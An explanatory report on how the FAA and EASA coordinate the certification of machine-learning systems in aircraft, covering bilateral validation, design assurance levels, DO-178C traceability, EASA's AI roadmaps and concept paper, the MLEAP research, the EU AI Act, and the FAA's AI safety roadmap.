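# FAA and EASA Coordination on Certifying AI in Aviation

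## How aircraft approvals cross the Atlantic, and why machine learning complicates them

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), based in Cologne, does much of the same work for the European Union. Both agencies write safety rules, examine new designs against them, and certify the designs that comply. They certify the design of a whole aircraft, an engine or a propeller by issuing a type certificate. The FAA also runs American air traffic control, while in Europe the national authorities keep some tasks, such as issuing the airworthiness certificate for each individual aircraft.

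The FAA and EASA are both working out how to certify aircraft systems that contain machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. They have a strong reason to work together. A Boeing sold to a German airline needs a design approved by EASA, and an Airbus sold to an American airline needs one approved by the FAA. Manufacturers that sell in both markets, including those that make components such as cameras and cockpit displays, therefore need both agencies to accept their designs. If the agencies require different proof that a trained system is safe, a manufacturer has to produce both kinds or give up a market.

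### The bilateral agreement

An aviation safety agreement between the United States and the European Union, in force since 2011, spares manufacturers most of this duplication. The working rules are in the FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (TIP). Revision 7 took effect in November 2023, and the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page lists one amendment since then, effective 10 June 2025. That amendment mostly concerns the paperwork for exported parts and does not change the criteria for how closely one agency reviews a design the other has approved.

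The basic principle is that each agency gives the other's certification the same validity as its own. The agency on the designer's side of the Atlantic does most of the checking, using both agencies' rules. The other agency then validates the result, which here means reviewing and accepting the first agency's approval, not testing a model on held-out data. If the two interpret a rule differently, the agency that wrote it decides what it means. Disputes go up through the management of both agencies to a joint oversight board, and some then go to the Certification Management Team, a forum that also includes Brazil and Canada.

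### One approval, step by step

Suppose an American company builds a camera system that uses a neural network to recognise runways, and wants to install it in an airliner type that both agencies have already approved. The company needs a supplemental type certificate, the approval for a major change to an existing design.

The company goes to the FAA first. The two settle which rules apply and the means of compliance, the methods the FAA will accept for showing that the system meets those rules. If the project raises a question that existing guidance does not answer, the FAA writes an issue paper explaining how it will resolve the question. (EASA's equivalent is a certification review item.) If the rules themselves do not cover a novel design feature, the FAA can add a requirement for it, called a special condition.

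To sell in Europe, the company then applies for EASA's validation through the FAA. The FAA classifies the project as Basic or Non-Basic, and EASA has to work with that classification. If EASA has doubts, it can mark the project for a later audit, but it cannot hold up the application in the meantime.

What happens next depends on the class:

- Acceptance covers minor changes, and Basic changes by the certificate holder that need no new or revised certificate. There is no application, and EASA issues nothing of its own.
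- Streamlined validation covers the other Basic projects. EASA issues its own certificate within 15 working days for a design change, or 20 for a type certificate, and does no technical review.
- Technical validation is for Non-Basic projects, and here EASA's engineers may examine the design.

A new type certificate for a whole aircraft is always Non-Basic. A major change, such as the runway camera, is Non-Basic if it meets any one of ten criteria listed by the FAA and EASA. An early neural-network project would very likely meet at least one, since the criteria include new technology, a novel application of existing technology, a means of compliance that the two agencies have not previously agreed on, and a new special condition.

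Technology counts as "new" only if it is new to the validating agency as a whole, so a review team that has never seen a neural network cannot invoke the criterion if colleagues elsewhere in the agency have. A means of compliance stops being new once both agencies have applied it in a similar context.

In a technical validation, EASA acknowledges the application within 10 working days and asks for anything missing within 30. It then draws up a work plan listing the areas it wants to examine, which must correspond to the criteria that made the project Non-Basic. If EASA wants to read a particular test report, it must justify that in the plan and get its own management's approval. It should not routinely treat a new means of compliance as a reason to read the underlying data. EASA may also decide that the application contains enough information and stop there, so novel technology allows a fuller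 review but doesn't require one. Finally, the FAA certifies that the camera meets EASA's requirements, and EASA issues its certificate. For a European product, the agencies swap roles.

The company can also apply to both agencies at the same time. That looks like the better choice for machine learning, because a company that waits for the FAA to finish may find out only then that EASA wants more testing or a different design. In a concurrent project, the agencies can write common issue papers and even agree on a single set of requirements.

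Some equipment is built to a technical standard order, a minimum performance standard for a type of article. The FAA and EASA accept each other's authorisations for such articles without review, so in principle even a box containing a trained model could qualify. However, the authorisation does not cover installation in an aircraft, so the hard questions about the model would arise again when the equipment is installed.

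In a joint statement on simplified validation, the FAA and EASA agreed to rely more on each other for lower-risk projects so that they can concentrate on innovative and higher-risk ones. In June 2026 they also committed to harmonising approval pathways for advanced technologies, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026).

### Hazard classes and assurance levels

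Machine learning is a hard case for the process the agencies use to approve ordinary software. In that process, engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed or malfunctioned. They put each failure into one of five hazard classes, and the class determines the design assurance level (DAL) of the software and electronics that perform the function. The table gives the usual figures for large airliners. Its last column shows how many objectives developers must meet under DO-178C, the airborne software standard that both agencies accept.

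| DAL | Hazard class | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | Much higher crew workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | Slightly higher workload | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
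| E | No safety effect | None | No limit | 0 |

The same failure can lead to a different level on a different aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for systems that could lead to loss of control.

The probabilities apply to whole systems. Engineers can work with them fairly directly for hardware, because tests and service records show how quickly parts wear out. Software, which does not wear out, fails when an input exposes a design mistake, and nobody can dependably calculate how often that will happen.

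### Why testing is not enough

The obvious alternative is to run the software for a very long time and count failures. Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs that chance to be 5% or less, which gives

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, T is about three billion hours without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of a thousand. One failure during that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and strictly speaking a change to the software restarts the count. Simulators can accumulate hours faster, but those hours count only to the extent that the simulation resembles the real world, which is hard to prove.

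The required testing falls to 30 million hours for a hazardous failure condition, 300,000 for a major one and only 3,000 for a minor one, which is an ordinary test campaign. Testing alone can therefore provide much of the evidence needed at level D, but almost none of it at level A.

### What DO-178C asks for instead

For the critical levels, the agencies rely on evidence about how developers built the software. The central idea in DO-178C is traceability. Developers derive high-level software requirements from what the system must do, then break those down into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. At the more demanding levels, they must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement.

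For example, a warning must sound when an aircraft descends below a certain height with its landing gear up. A low-level requirement gives the height and the sensor to read, a line of code compares the reading with that height, and test cases check the code just above and just below the threshold. Developers then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. At level A, developers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

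Evidence produced under DO-178C gives reviewers reason to believe that the software does what its requirements call for and nothing else, but it does not provide a failure rate. Because the FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C, the same evidence serves both agencies.

### What a trained network breaks

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers the network multiplies by, called weights, until its outputs match a set of examples well enough. For the runway camera, engineers can write the top-level requirement, such as detecting a runway from three miles away in daylight. But they cannot write the low-level requirements describing which patterns of pixels make up a runway, which is largely why they need the network.

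The FAA describes the links between levels of requirements as "broken" where the trained network takes the place of the low-level requirements. The designer cannot derive requirements that describe the network directly, so cannot show that they cover the higher-level requirements. The network may have thousands of weights, and no engineer can trace any one of them to a specific requirement.

Machine learning weakens other checks too. The same few lines of code run for every image, so a handful of test pictures can exercise nearly all of the program but show very little about how it handles snow or glare. Engineers normally list the ways a component can fail and trace the effects of each, but the FAA warns that a network's abnormal behaviour may not be identifiable in advance.

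EASA reached a similar conclusion early, stating in its first AI roadmap that data-driven learning techniques "cannot be assessed through traditional approaches" (EASA, 2020). In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said more mildly that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully through requirements, and that reviewers cannot separate it from the data and the learning process. For example, a training set with too few wet runways is in effect a design error that inspecting the code would not reveal.

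Much of the existing system still applies. The FAA's rules for aircraft equipment require that a system perform its intended function and that any failures be mitigated to an acceptable level, and the agency expects those rules to be adequate for networks that stay fixed in service. After training, the network is a mathematical function, and engineers can trace the code that computes it back to the function's definition in the usual way. The gap in traceability is between what the system is supposed to do and what the network has learned. The FAA suggests that extensive stress testing may help fill this gap. Given the arithmetic above, that is plausible for low-criticality functions, but at level A the testing would need a lot of support from other evidence.

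Companies have to negotiate their means of compliance project by project because trained models have no counterpart to DO-178C, though an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to supply one. If the two agencies come to use the same methods, those methods will stop being new, and one of the triggers for a technical validation will no longer apply. If their guidance diverges enough to affect safety, the TIP allows either agency to put the subject on a public list of "safety emphasis items". Any major change that touches an item on that list is normally Non-Basic, even if the technology has become familiar.

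### Main documents, 2020 to 2026

- February 2020: EASA publishes its AI Roadmap 1.0.
- May 2023: EASA publishes Roadmap 2.0.
- March 2024: EASA publishes Issue 02 of its concept paper, with guidance for systems that assist people or cooperate with them.
- July 2024: the FAA's head of aviation safety, David Boulter, signs its AI roadmap, which the agency releases in August.
- November 2025: EASA publishes NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for AI rules. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had yet to respond to them, as Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported.
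- June 2026: EASA (2026) releases a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends to advanced automation, and takes comments until 12 August.

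## EASA's framework, from roadmap to proposed rules

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018. Its work led to the 2020 roadmap, then voluntary guidance and, in November 2025, a first set of proposed specifications.

### The two roadmaps

Roadmap 1.0 centred on learning assurance, the planned activities that show that the data, the training and the resulting model are fit for the intended function. Because engineers cannot write detailed requirements for a trained network, EASA proposed focusing instead on the data sets, detecting bias, measuring accuracy and new verification methods. It expected the general safety rule for airliner systems to remain usable if new means of compliance filled the gap.

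EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) kept that idea and expanded the first roadmap's focus beyond machine learning to include statistical methods, systems that reason from stored rules or knowledge, and hybrids of these. EASA did this partly because aviation's safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based designs.

The second roadmap also moved the expected dates:

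| Milestone | Roadmap 1.0 (2020) | Roadmap 2.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew assistance | 2022–2025 | 2023–2025 or later |
| Human-AI teaming | 2025–2030 | 2025–2035 or later |
| Single-pilot airliners | 2030 | About 2035 |
| Autonomous airliners | From 2035 | Probably after 2050 |
| First guidance on advanced automation | 2024 | 2025 |
| Final guidance on advanced automation | 2028 | 2028 |

The aircraft dates are industry forecasts, not EASA targets. Over three years, the forecast date for single-pilot airliners slipped by five years. EASA's own work has also slipped, as it did not publish its first guidance on advanced automation until June 2026.

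EASA divides that work into three phases. The first was exploration and early guidance. The second is consolidation, which Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates to 2024–2027. In the third, "pushing barriers", EASA will adapt the framework to later innovation.

### The AI levels

EASA sorts AI applications by how the work is divided between the person and the machine. The sub-levels below come from Roadmap 2.0. Some of the examples are EASA's, and the others are only illustrations.

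| Level | Role of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Gathers or improves information | Sorting pre-flight notices so that pilots see the most critical first |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Recommending an airport for a diversion |
| 2A: cooperation | Decides and acts within a fixed division of tasks, under human oversight | Taxiing an airliner along a route the pilot has accepted |
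| 2B: collaboration | Works with a person towards a shared goal, and the two can reallocate tasks | A virtual co-pilot in a single-pilot airliner |
| 3A: advanced automation, overridable | Decides and acts, but a person can step in | A drone that flies itself while a remote pilot watches |
| 3B: advanced automation, non-overridable | Decides and acts, and nobody can step in | A drone that lands itself after losing its control link |

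In its 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA added a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information automatically, with no direct user and no link to a decision.

EASA assesses a system's criticality separately from its level, because a higher level does not necessarily mean a more dangerous system. The runway camera described earlier might only be Level 1, yet a crew that trusts a false runway on the display could crash.

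### What the concept paper asks for

EASA's concept paper contains the detailed guidance. Issue 01, from December 2021, covered Level 1. Issue 02, which runs to 283 pages, added Level 2. It applies only to machine learning, including deep learning. Large language models fall into the hybrid category, which Issue 02 leaves for later.

The concept paper is not law, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA can use it in a certification review item, so an applicant who ignores it takes a risk. By 2023 EASA was applying its early guidance to certification projects through special conditions.

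**Intended use and operating domain.** The applicant first describes who will use the system, for what task and under what conditions. For the runway camera, the conditions would include the types of runway, the distances, the weather and the light. The applicant then defines a narrower operational design domain (ODD) for the trained component, which sets the range of inputs it has to handle. Much of the later evidence depends on this definition, which is hard to write because nobody can list every combination of pixels that counts as "light rain at dusk". Werner, Christensen and colleagues noted in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that further guidance on these concepts was missing.

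The safety assessment uses the usual hazard analysis, but engineers must also include the model's measured error rate and known limits. A separate security assessment covers new forms of attack, such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training examples.

The **ethics-based assessment** comes from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, and the concept paper includes an aviation version of the accompanying questionnaire. The topics in Waller's overview include emotional attachment to the system, privacy, unfair bias, environmental impact and the loss of human skills. Several have little to do with a runway camera, but the loss of skills is relevant because pilots who always have the camera may get worse at judging an approach by eye.

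**Learning assurance.** EASA sets this out as a W-shaped process. The conventional path from requirements down to code and back up through testing forms a V. A trained model needs a second V because engineers verify it twice, once after training and again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware. In simplified form, the steps for the camera would be:

1. Engineers turn the needs of the aircraft system into requirements for the network, such as how often it must find a runway and how precisely.
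2. They collect and label images, check them against the ODD and divide them into three sets. The training set adjusts the network's weights, the validation set helps choose settings such as the number of layers, and the test set stays apart for measuring the result.
3. They choose a type of network and train it.
4. They verify the trained model on images it has not seen, including difficult ones.
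5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer. This may mean storing the weights less precisely, which can change the outputs.
6. They verify the installed version, checking that the conversion has preserved the behaviour they measured before.
7. They independently check the data and the learning process. Ordinary system-level testing then takes over.

EASA describes data management as "a proxy for requirements traceability". The developer cannot trace a model's weights to requirements, but can show which images represent a given requirement, such as working in rain. This link is weaker than the one in DO-178C because the data may lack some kind of rain without anyone noticing.

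The process assumes that the model stops changing before it enters service. EASA considers learning during operation incompatible with current certification processes.

Roadmap 1.0 treated explainability as one subject, but EASA now divides it by audience. Developers and auditors need to know how a model reaches its results, and investigators need recorded data after an accident. Roadmap 1.0 gives the example of a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The network was fairly accurate, so people found the fault only when they examined which features it used. Pilots and controllers need a short explanation that arrives in time to act on.

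The **human factors** part covers explanations for users, interface design, and the handling of errors and failures. For Level 2, it adds human-AI teaming, a term the FAA objects to. EASA's 2026 paper says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person also has training, suitable alerts and a realistic way to take over.

**Safety risk mitigation.** EASA accepts that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" as far as they should. They must then deal with the remaining risk in another way. For the camera, this could mean comparing its output with satellite navigation and switching the camera off when the two disagree.

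### How the demands scale

The AI level and the criticality of the application determine how much an applicant has to do. Every applicant performs the full initial analysis, from intended use to ethics, but the depth of the assurance, human-factors and mitigation work varies. In Waller's slides, for example, some ethics objectives apply from Level 1 and others only from Level 2. The design assurance level reflects criticality, as it does for ordinary software, so a highly critical Level 1 system may need more evidence about its data and training than a low-criticality Level 2 system.

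EASA takes a similar view of AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. EASA wants people who rely on the output without such a check to qualify the tool in proportion to the risk.

### What MLEAP tested

The concept paper tells developers to show that their data are representative and their model robust, but EASA had no settled method to recommend for several of these objectives. It commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reported the results in *MLEAP* in May 2024.

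The team used three aviation cases. One system transcribed air traffic controllers' speech, and its target was to get at most 10% of words wrong despite noise and differing accents. Another checked photographs of aircraft for dents and lightning damage, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third used neural networks to reproduce the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

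The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. It then tested methods for measuring completeness and representativeness in tabular, image and speech data. None of the methods could isolate even a subset of the factors, and the speech experiments gave no useful result. The team still found most of the methods promising, but only if they were combined and an expert interpreted the results. It recommended using the ODD to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's mistakes to find what data is missing.

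The second topic was generalisation, meaning how well a model performs on data it has not seen. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse that performance can be than performance on the training data. A simple textbook version shows how such bounds work and where they fail. Suppose k bits are enough to store all the network's weights, so that at most 2^k different networks are possible. For any one of them, the chance that n random examples understate its true error rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Multiplying this by 2^k, to allow for training having picked any of the networks, and setting the result to 5% gives

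ε = √((k ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

For a small network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each and 10 million examples, ε is about 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to be useful. For a network with a million weights of 32 bits each, the same number of examples gives an ε of about 105 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

MLEAP tested more refined bounds and found much the same problem. The bounds gave precise results for moderately sized networks but inconclusive results for deep ones. Even a good bound assumes that the examples resemble what the aircraft will encounter, and the problem of obtaining representative data remains unsolved.

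The team also questioned what a target such as 95% accuracy means. The 5% of results that are wrong might be scattered and harmless, or they might include every case of one rare and dangerous kind of damage. An applicant therefore has to examine the individual errors and determine whether the rest of the system can catch them.

The team compared three kinds of methods for assessing robustness. Statistical tests are the easiest to run but cannot sample every possible input. Field trials and expert judgement are practical but give less confidence, so the team suggested them mainly for less critical applications. Formal methods offer mathematical proof, but usually only of local properties. For example, a proof might show that no slight change in brightness makes the network lose the runway in one particular image, but it would not apply to other images. Proofs covering all inputs are feasible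 only for some models with few inputs.

Galibert and colleagues concluded that EASA's robustness and stability requirements are workable if developers combine these methods. That seems fair for small networks and less critical functions. But for a deep vision network at level A or B, the results suggest that developers would need to supplement learning assurance with substantial safety risk mitigation.

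### From guidance to law

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight (Chapter III, Section 2). For aviation, the Act works mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones take those requirements into account. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore encounter most of the requirements in aviation rules that EASA writes.

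EASA is writing those rules under a rulemaking task called RMT.0742. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, take Issue 02 of the concept paper as the starting point and list 17 regulations or regulatory frameworks that EASA may need to amend. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) gives this timetable for the four subtasks:

| Subtask | Consultation | Adoption |
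|---|---|---|
| 1. General framework for AI trustworthiness | Late 2025 | EASA decision in 2027 |
| 2. General means of compliance and guidance | 2025 | EASA decision in 2027 |
| 3. Changes for the domains named in Article 108 | Early 2026 | Commission regulation and EASA decision in 2027 |
| 4. Changes for other domains, such as aerodromes | Late 2026 | Commission regulation in 2028 |

The first product is NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, which EASA describes as a set of detailed specifications responding to the AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven AI, and its main subjects are AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal focuses on the scope of AI techniques, the classification of systems, the operational domain, risk assessment and human-centred design.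 His list largely follows the order of the concept paper.

The legal form has changed since 2023. Roadmap 2.0 planned a new "Part-AI", with requirements for authorities, organisations and AI trustworthiness. The timetable now shows no Commission regulation for the first two subtasks, so EASA can adopt the general framework by its own decision. That should be quicker and make the framework easier to revise as the technology changes. However, the specifications will have little binding force until the regulations for each domain refer to them, which the second proposal is meant to achieve. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that EASA planned this proposal for 2026. As of September, it had not yet appeared, according to Ryan.

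### Objections from pilots

The clearest public criticism during the consultation came from pilots. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, wants AI systems to be transparent, open to scrutiny and accessible after a failure. Halldale quotes the ECA as saying that "black box" systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, and that the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding. In January 2026, *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) reported on a joint position paper in which the ECA and IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, insist on keeping human authority.

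In its 2026 paper, which is not a formal reply to the comments, EASA agrees with part of the criticism, stating that AI cannot lower safety expectations. EASA and the ECA probably disagree mainly about how much understanding is enough. On a strict reading, the ECA's condition would rule out most deep networks, because nobody can follow their processing in a meaningful way. EASA's framework would allow some of them if the applicant can test them thoroughly and limit the harm from a wrong answer. MLEAP's results partly support the pilots on this point, since the available proofs cover so little of what a large network might do.

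### Dates for high-risk systems, and Issue 03

The AI Act's deadlines have moved. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed simplifying how the Act takes effect, and it also amends the basic aviation regulation. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for some systems and 2 August 2027 for others. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the latest dates under the amendments are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Aviation receives the requirements through its own rules, so the timetable of RMT.0742 matters more than these dates to most aircraft projects.

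EASA's proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which NPA 2025-07 does not cover. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from a score that rewards good results. There may be no labelled examples to check, so the evidence has to come from the simulator and the scoring rule. Symbolic AI works from explicit rules and stored knowledge, which people can read but which may be incomplete or contradictory.

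Issue 03 also covers Level 3, where EASA says the user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". The guidance for Levels 1 and 2 relies on a person on the spot to notice a wrong answer and take over, and Level 3 removes that safeguard. Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under Roadmap 2.0. On 5 December 2026, EASA still listed it as "Proposed Issue 3".

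## The FAA's roadmap compared with EASA's framework

The FAA started later than EASA. In 2022 its research advisory committee recommended a roadmap to reduce uncertainty in the industry, and the agency hired Trung Pham as its chief scientific and technical adviser on AI. In *I'm Here to Learn*, an interview by Adams, Pham credits EASA with helping to explain the problem at the start. The roadmap the FAA released in 2024 is much shorter than EASA's concept paper. It contains principles and a work plan, not a list of objectives for applicants to meet.

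### The FAA's method

The FAA holds that existing aviation rules apply to AI unless they prove inadequate. Its performance-based rules for aircraft equipment specify what a system must achieve and let the designer choose the technology, so the FAA expects them to work for a neural network that does not change in service.

The FAA calls such a network learned AI. The developer may retrain it on data collected in service, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. Learning AI keeps changing in operation, so nobody can check every version in advance. The safety evidence would have to cover the learning mechanism, and the FAA thinks this may take new rules, such as recurrent certification. The agency has made learning AI a low priority. In 2024 it estimated that harmonised methods for high-criticality learned AI might be possible in three to five years, and that learning AI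 would probably still be in early research after three years.

The FAA also wants to begin where mistakes cost least, with experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would have only minor effects. It plans to turn the experience into general guidance in stages:

1. The FAA and an applicant settle the novel questions in an issue paper for one project. Special conditions record any new requirements and inform later projects.
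2. After several similar projects, the FAA writes a certification position paper with stable policy for that use of AI.
3. The FAA then issues advisory circulars, which give applicants in general an accepted way to comply, and harmonises them with other authorities.

Collins Aerospace has taken a small neural network through the first stage. Collins used it to recommend cruise altitudes, in place of a calculation that needed far more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function was only DAL D. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes the project as part of a comparison of the two agencies. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, presented the paper at the European Rotorcraft Forum in September 2025.

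Collins sent the FAA a white paper on the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on an issue paper covering several technical standard orders. Kyle Ford of Collins told an industry panel that this took more than a year of direct work with the FAA, and that the aim was to test the certification path rather than add a capability (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

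Unlike the runway camera, the Collins network replaces a known calculation, so engineers can run the original and compare the answers. The FAA plans to study this kind of use and two harder ones: recognising features in an image and perceiving an aircraft's surroundings. No formula gives the right answer in those two cases, so developers have to rely on labelled data.

### What the FAA wants to know about a model

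In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list. It expects applicants to write requirements based on them and then show that the installed system meets those requirements. For the runway camera, they would be roughly:

- **Precision:** how closely the network's outputs match the runway positions in the labelled images.
- **Behaviour:** what the network does within its operational design domain (ODD), and what it does outside it, for example when it sees a motorway.
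- **Expected error:** a statistical estimate of how wrong it will be on new images.
- **Level of confidence:** a statistical measure of how good the output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the image changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

If the camera finds the runway in all of 3,000 independent test images, its developer can be 95% confident that it misses the runway in fewer than about 1 in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies to failure-free flight hours. But the figure holds only for conditions like those in the test, so 3,000 daylight images can't establish the error rate at dusk. The data therefore have to be complete, and Pham told Adams that nobody knows how to assure this.

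### The Overarching Properties

Applicants also need a way to assemble such evidence into an argument that the system is safe. The FAA and NASA are studying the Overarching Properties for this purpose. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, give the definitions, which in plainer words are:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete, given what the system is really supposed to do.
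- **Correctness:** the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

An applicant breaks each property down into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test report, can support each one directly. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim despite the evidence. The amount of evidence needed depends on the consequences of failure. Unlike DO-178C, the method does not prescribe development steps, so an applicant who cannot trace a network's weights to requirements can offer other evidence.

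For the runway camera, intent would cover the distances, weather and runway types, and correctness would be shown largely through tests. Innocuity is harder to show, because nobody can trace the weights to requirements, and the camera may have learned to respond to shadows or taxiway markings without anyone knowing. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

Researchers at GE have been trying the method on progressively harder cases with FAA funding. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) follows a DAL D example and applies the method to a hypothetical system that uses three cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. The researchers found the approach promising but in need of further work. Their report is not FAA policy, and the Overarching Properties are not yet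 a standard route to approval.

### The promised documents

The FAA set these dates for its main certification documents on AI:

| Document | Purpose | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Ask applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early | Draft in late 2024 |
| Policy memo | List points to consider when drafting an issue paper | Draft in late 2024 |
| Certification position papers | Set stable policy for particular uses | Early 2026 |
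| Advisory circulars | Give general guidance | No date |

By December 2026 the FAA did not appear to have published any of them. On 28 September, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, though the FAA could have released one earlier or privately. The roadmap still seems to be at Version I, although the FAA planned to update it periodically.

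The delay matters because the FAA's method depends on sharing what it learns. The agency's training plan mentions a "generic issue paper", so its staff may already have a template. But until the position papers come out, a company planning its first AI project has little public detail on what the FAA accepted from Collins or why.

### Where the agencies agree

Both agencies want to start with models that no longer change after training. Both rely on the established system safety assessment to decide how much rigour a function needs, and neither lowers the assurance level just because a neural network is a small part of a larger system. They also support consensus standards and are helping to write ED-324/ARP6983.

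EASA is nearly as cautious as the FAA about critical functions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only supervised learning done before installation, and no machine-learning components at DAL A or B. A manufacturer with a highly critical vision system therefore could not expect easy approval from either agency.

### How much the differences matter

Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's approach "top-down, standards-first" and the FAA's "bottom-up, applications-first". These labels describe the agencies' plans well, but their current projects differ less, because EASA also handles early applications one at a time, through special conditions and certification review items. The practical difference is that EASA applicants can read the objectives in the concept paper before they design anything, whereas FAA applicants must learn much of what they need by talking to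 the agency.

A more important difference may be what each agency counts as evidence. The FAA is concerned that the draft joint standard concentrates on the development process and doesn't cover the finished model enough. EASA's learning assurance covers both. A company that has followed EASA's process would probably have most of the evidence the FAA wants, perhaps in another form. Meeting EASA's requirements would be harder for a company that has only measured the FAA's six characteristics, because records of data collection and training are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

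**The human role.** The FAA classifies AI by whether it keeps learning and by the consequences of failure. EASA also assigns levels based on how people and machines divide the work. The FAA treats the pilot's role as a matter of human factors and automation rather than AI, unless AI brings risks that other automation does not. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) covers highly automated aircraft of all types, including drones and air taxis. Head (2025) reported in *FAA to clarify its automation approach in forthcoming framework document* that the framework applies regardless of the underlying technology.

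For a camera that only advises the pilot, the two classifications should lead to similar work, with some extra documentation for EASA. The work could differ more for a system that acts without a pilot, because EASA's guidance for Level 3 is so new. EASA's levels are also useful outside Europe. Paul and colleagues analysed their runway system at both Level 2, where a human can override it, and Level 3B, where nobody can.

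**Scope.** The FAA's roadmap covers aircraft and related systems used in flight, and the agency planned a separate strategy for its other uses of AI. EASA's framework also covers air traffic management, aerodromes and other domains. The difference in scope has little direct effect on an avionics manufacturer, but a company selling speech recognition to air traffic controllers can consult EASA's guidance and will find little about its product in the FAA's roadmap.

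The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act that binds the FAA. The roadmap refers to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the certification plan is based on existing aviation law. The FAA can therefore change its approach relatively easily, and can also let its deadlines pass. EASA has to take the AI Act's requirements into account, so it has less freedom to drop an objective that turns out to add little.

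The FAA excludes ethics from its roadmap because its authority covers only safety, but it does address bias that could make a system unsafe. Its example is a pilot-health monitor that works better for some ethnic groups than others. The designer would have to show that the monitor works for all pilots. EASA would probably ask for much the same evidence, along with answers to the rest of its ethics questionnaire.

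A monitor could meet the minimum standard for every group but still work better for some. The FAA's roadmap calls for performance "without unfair advantages", which suggests that this would be a problem. But Pham told Adams that the agency does not know whether it has the authority to require equal recognition rates once a system is good enough to be safe, and said the question was still being debated.

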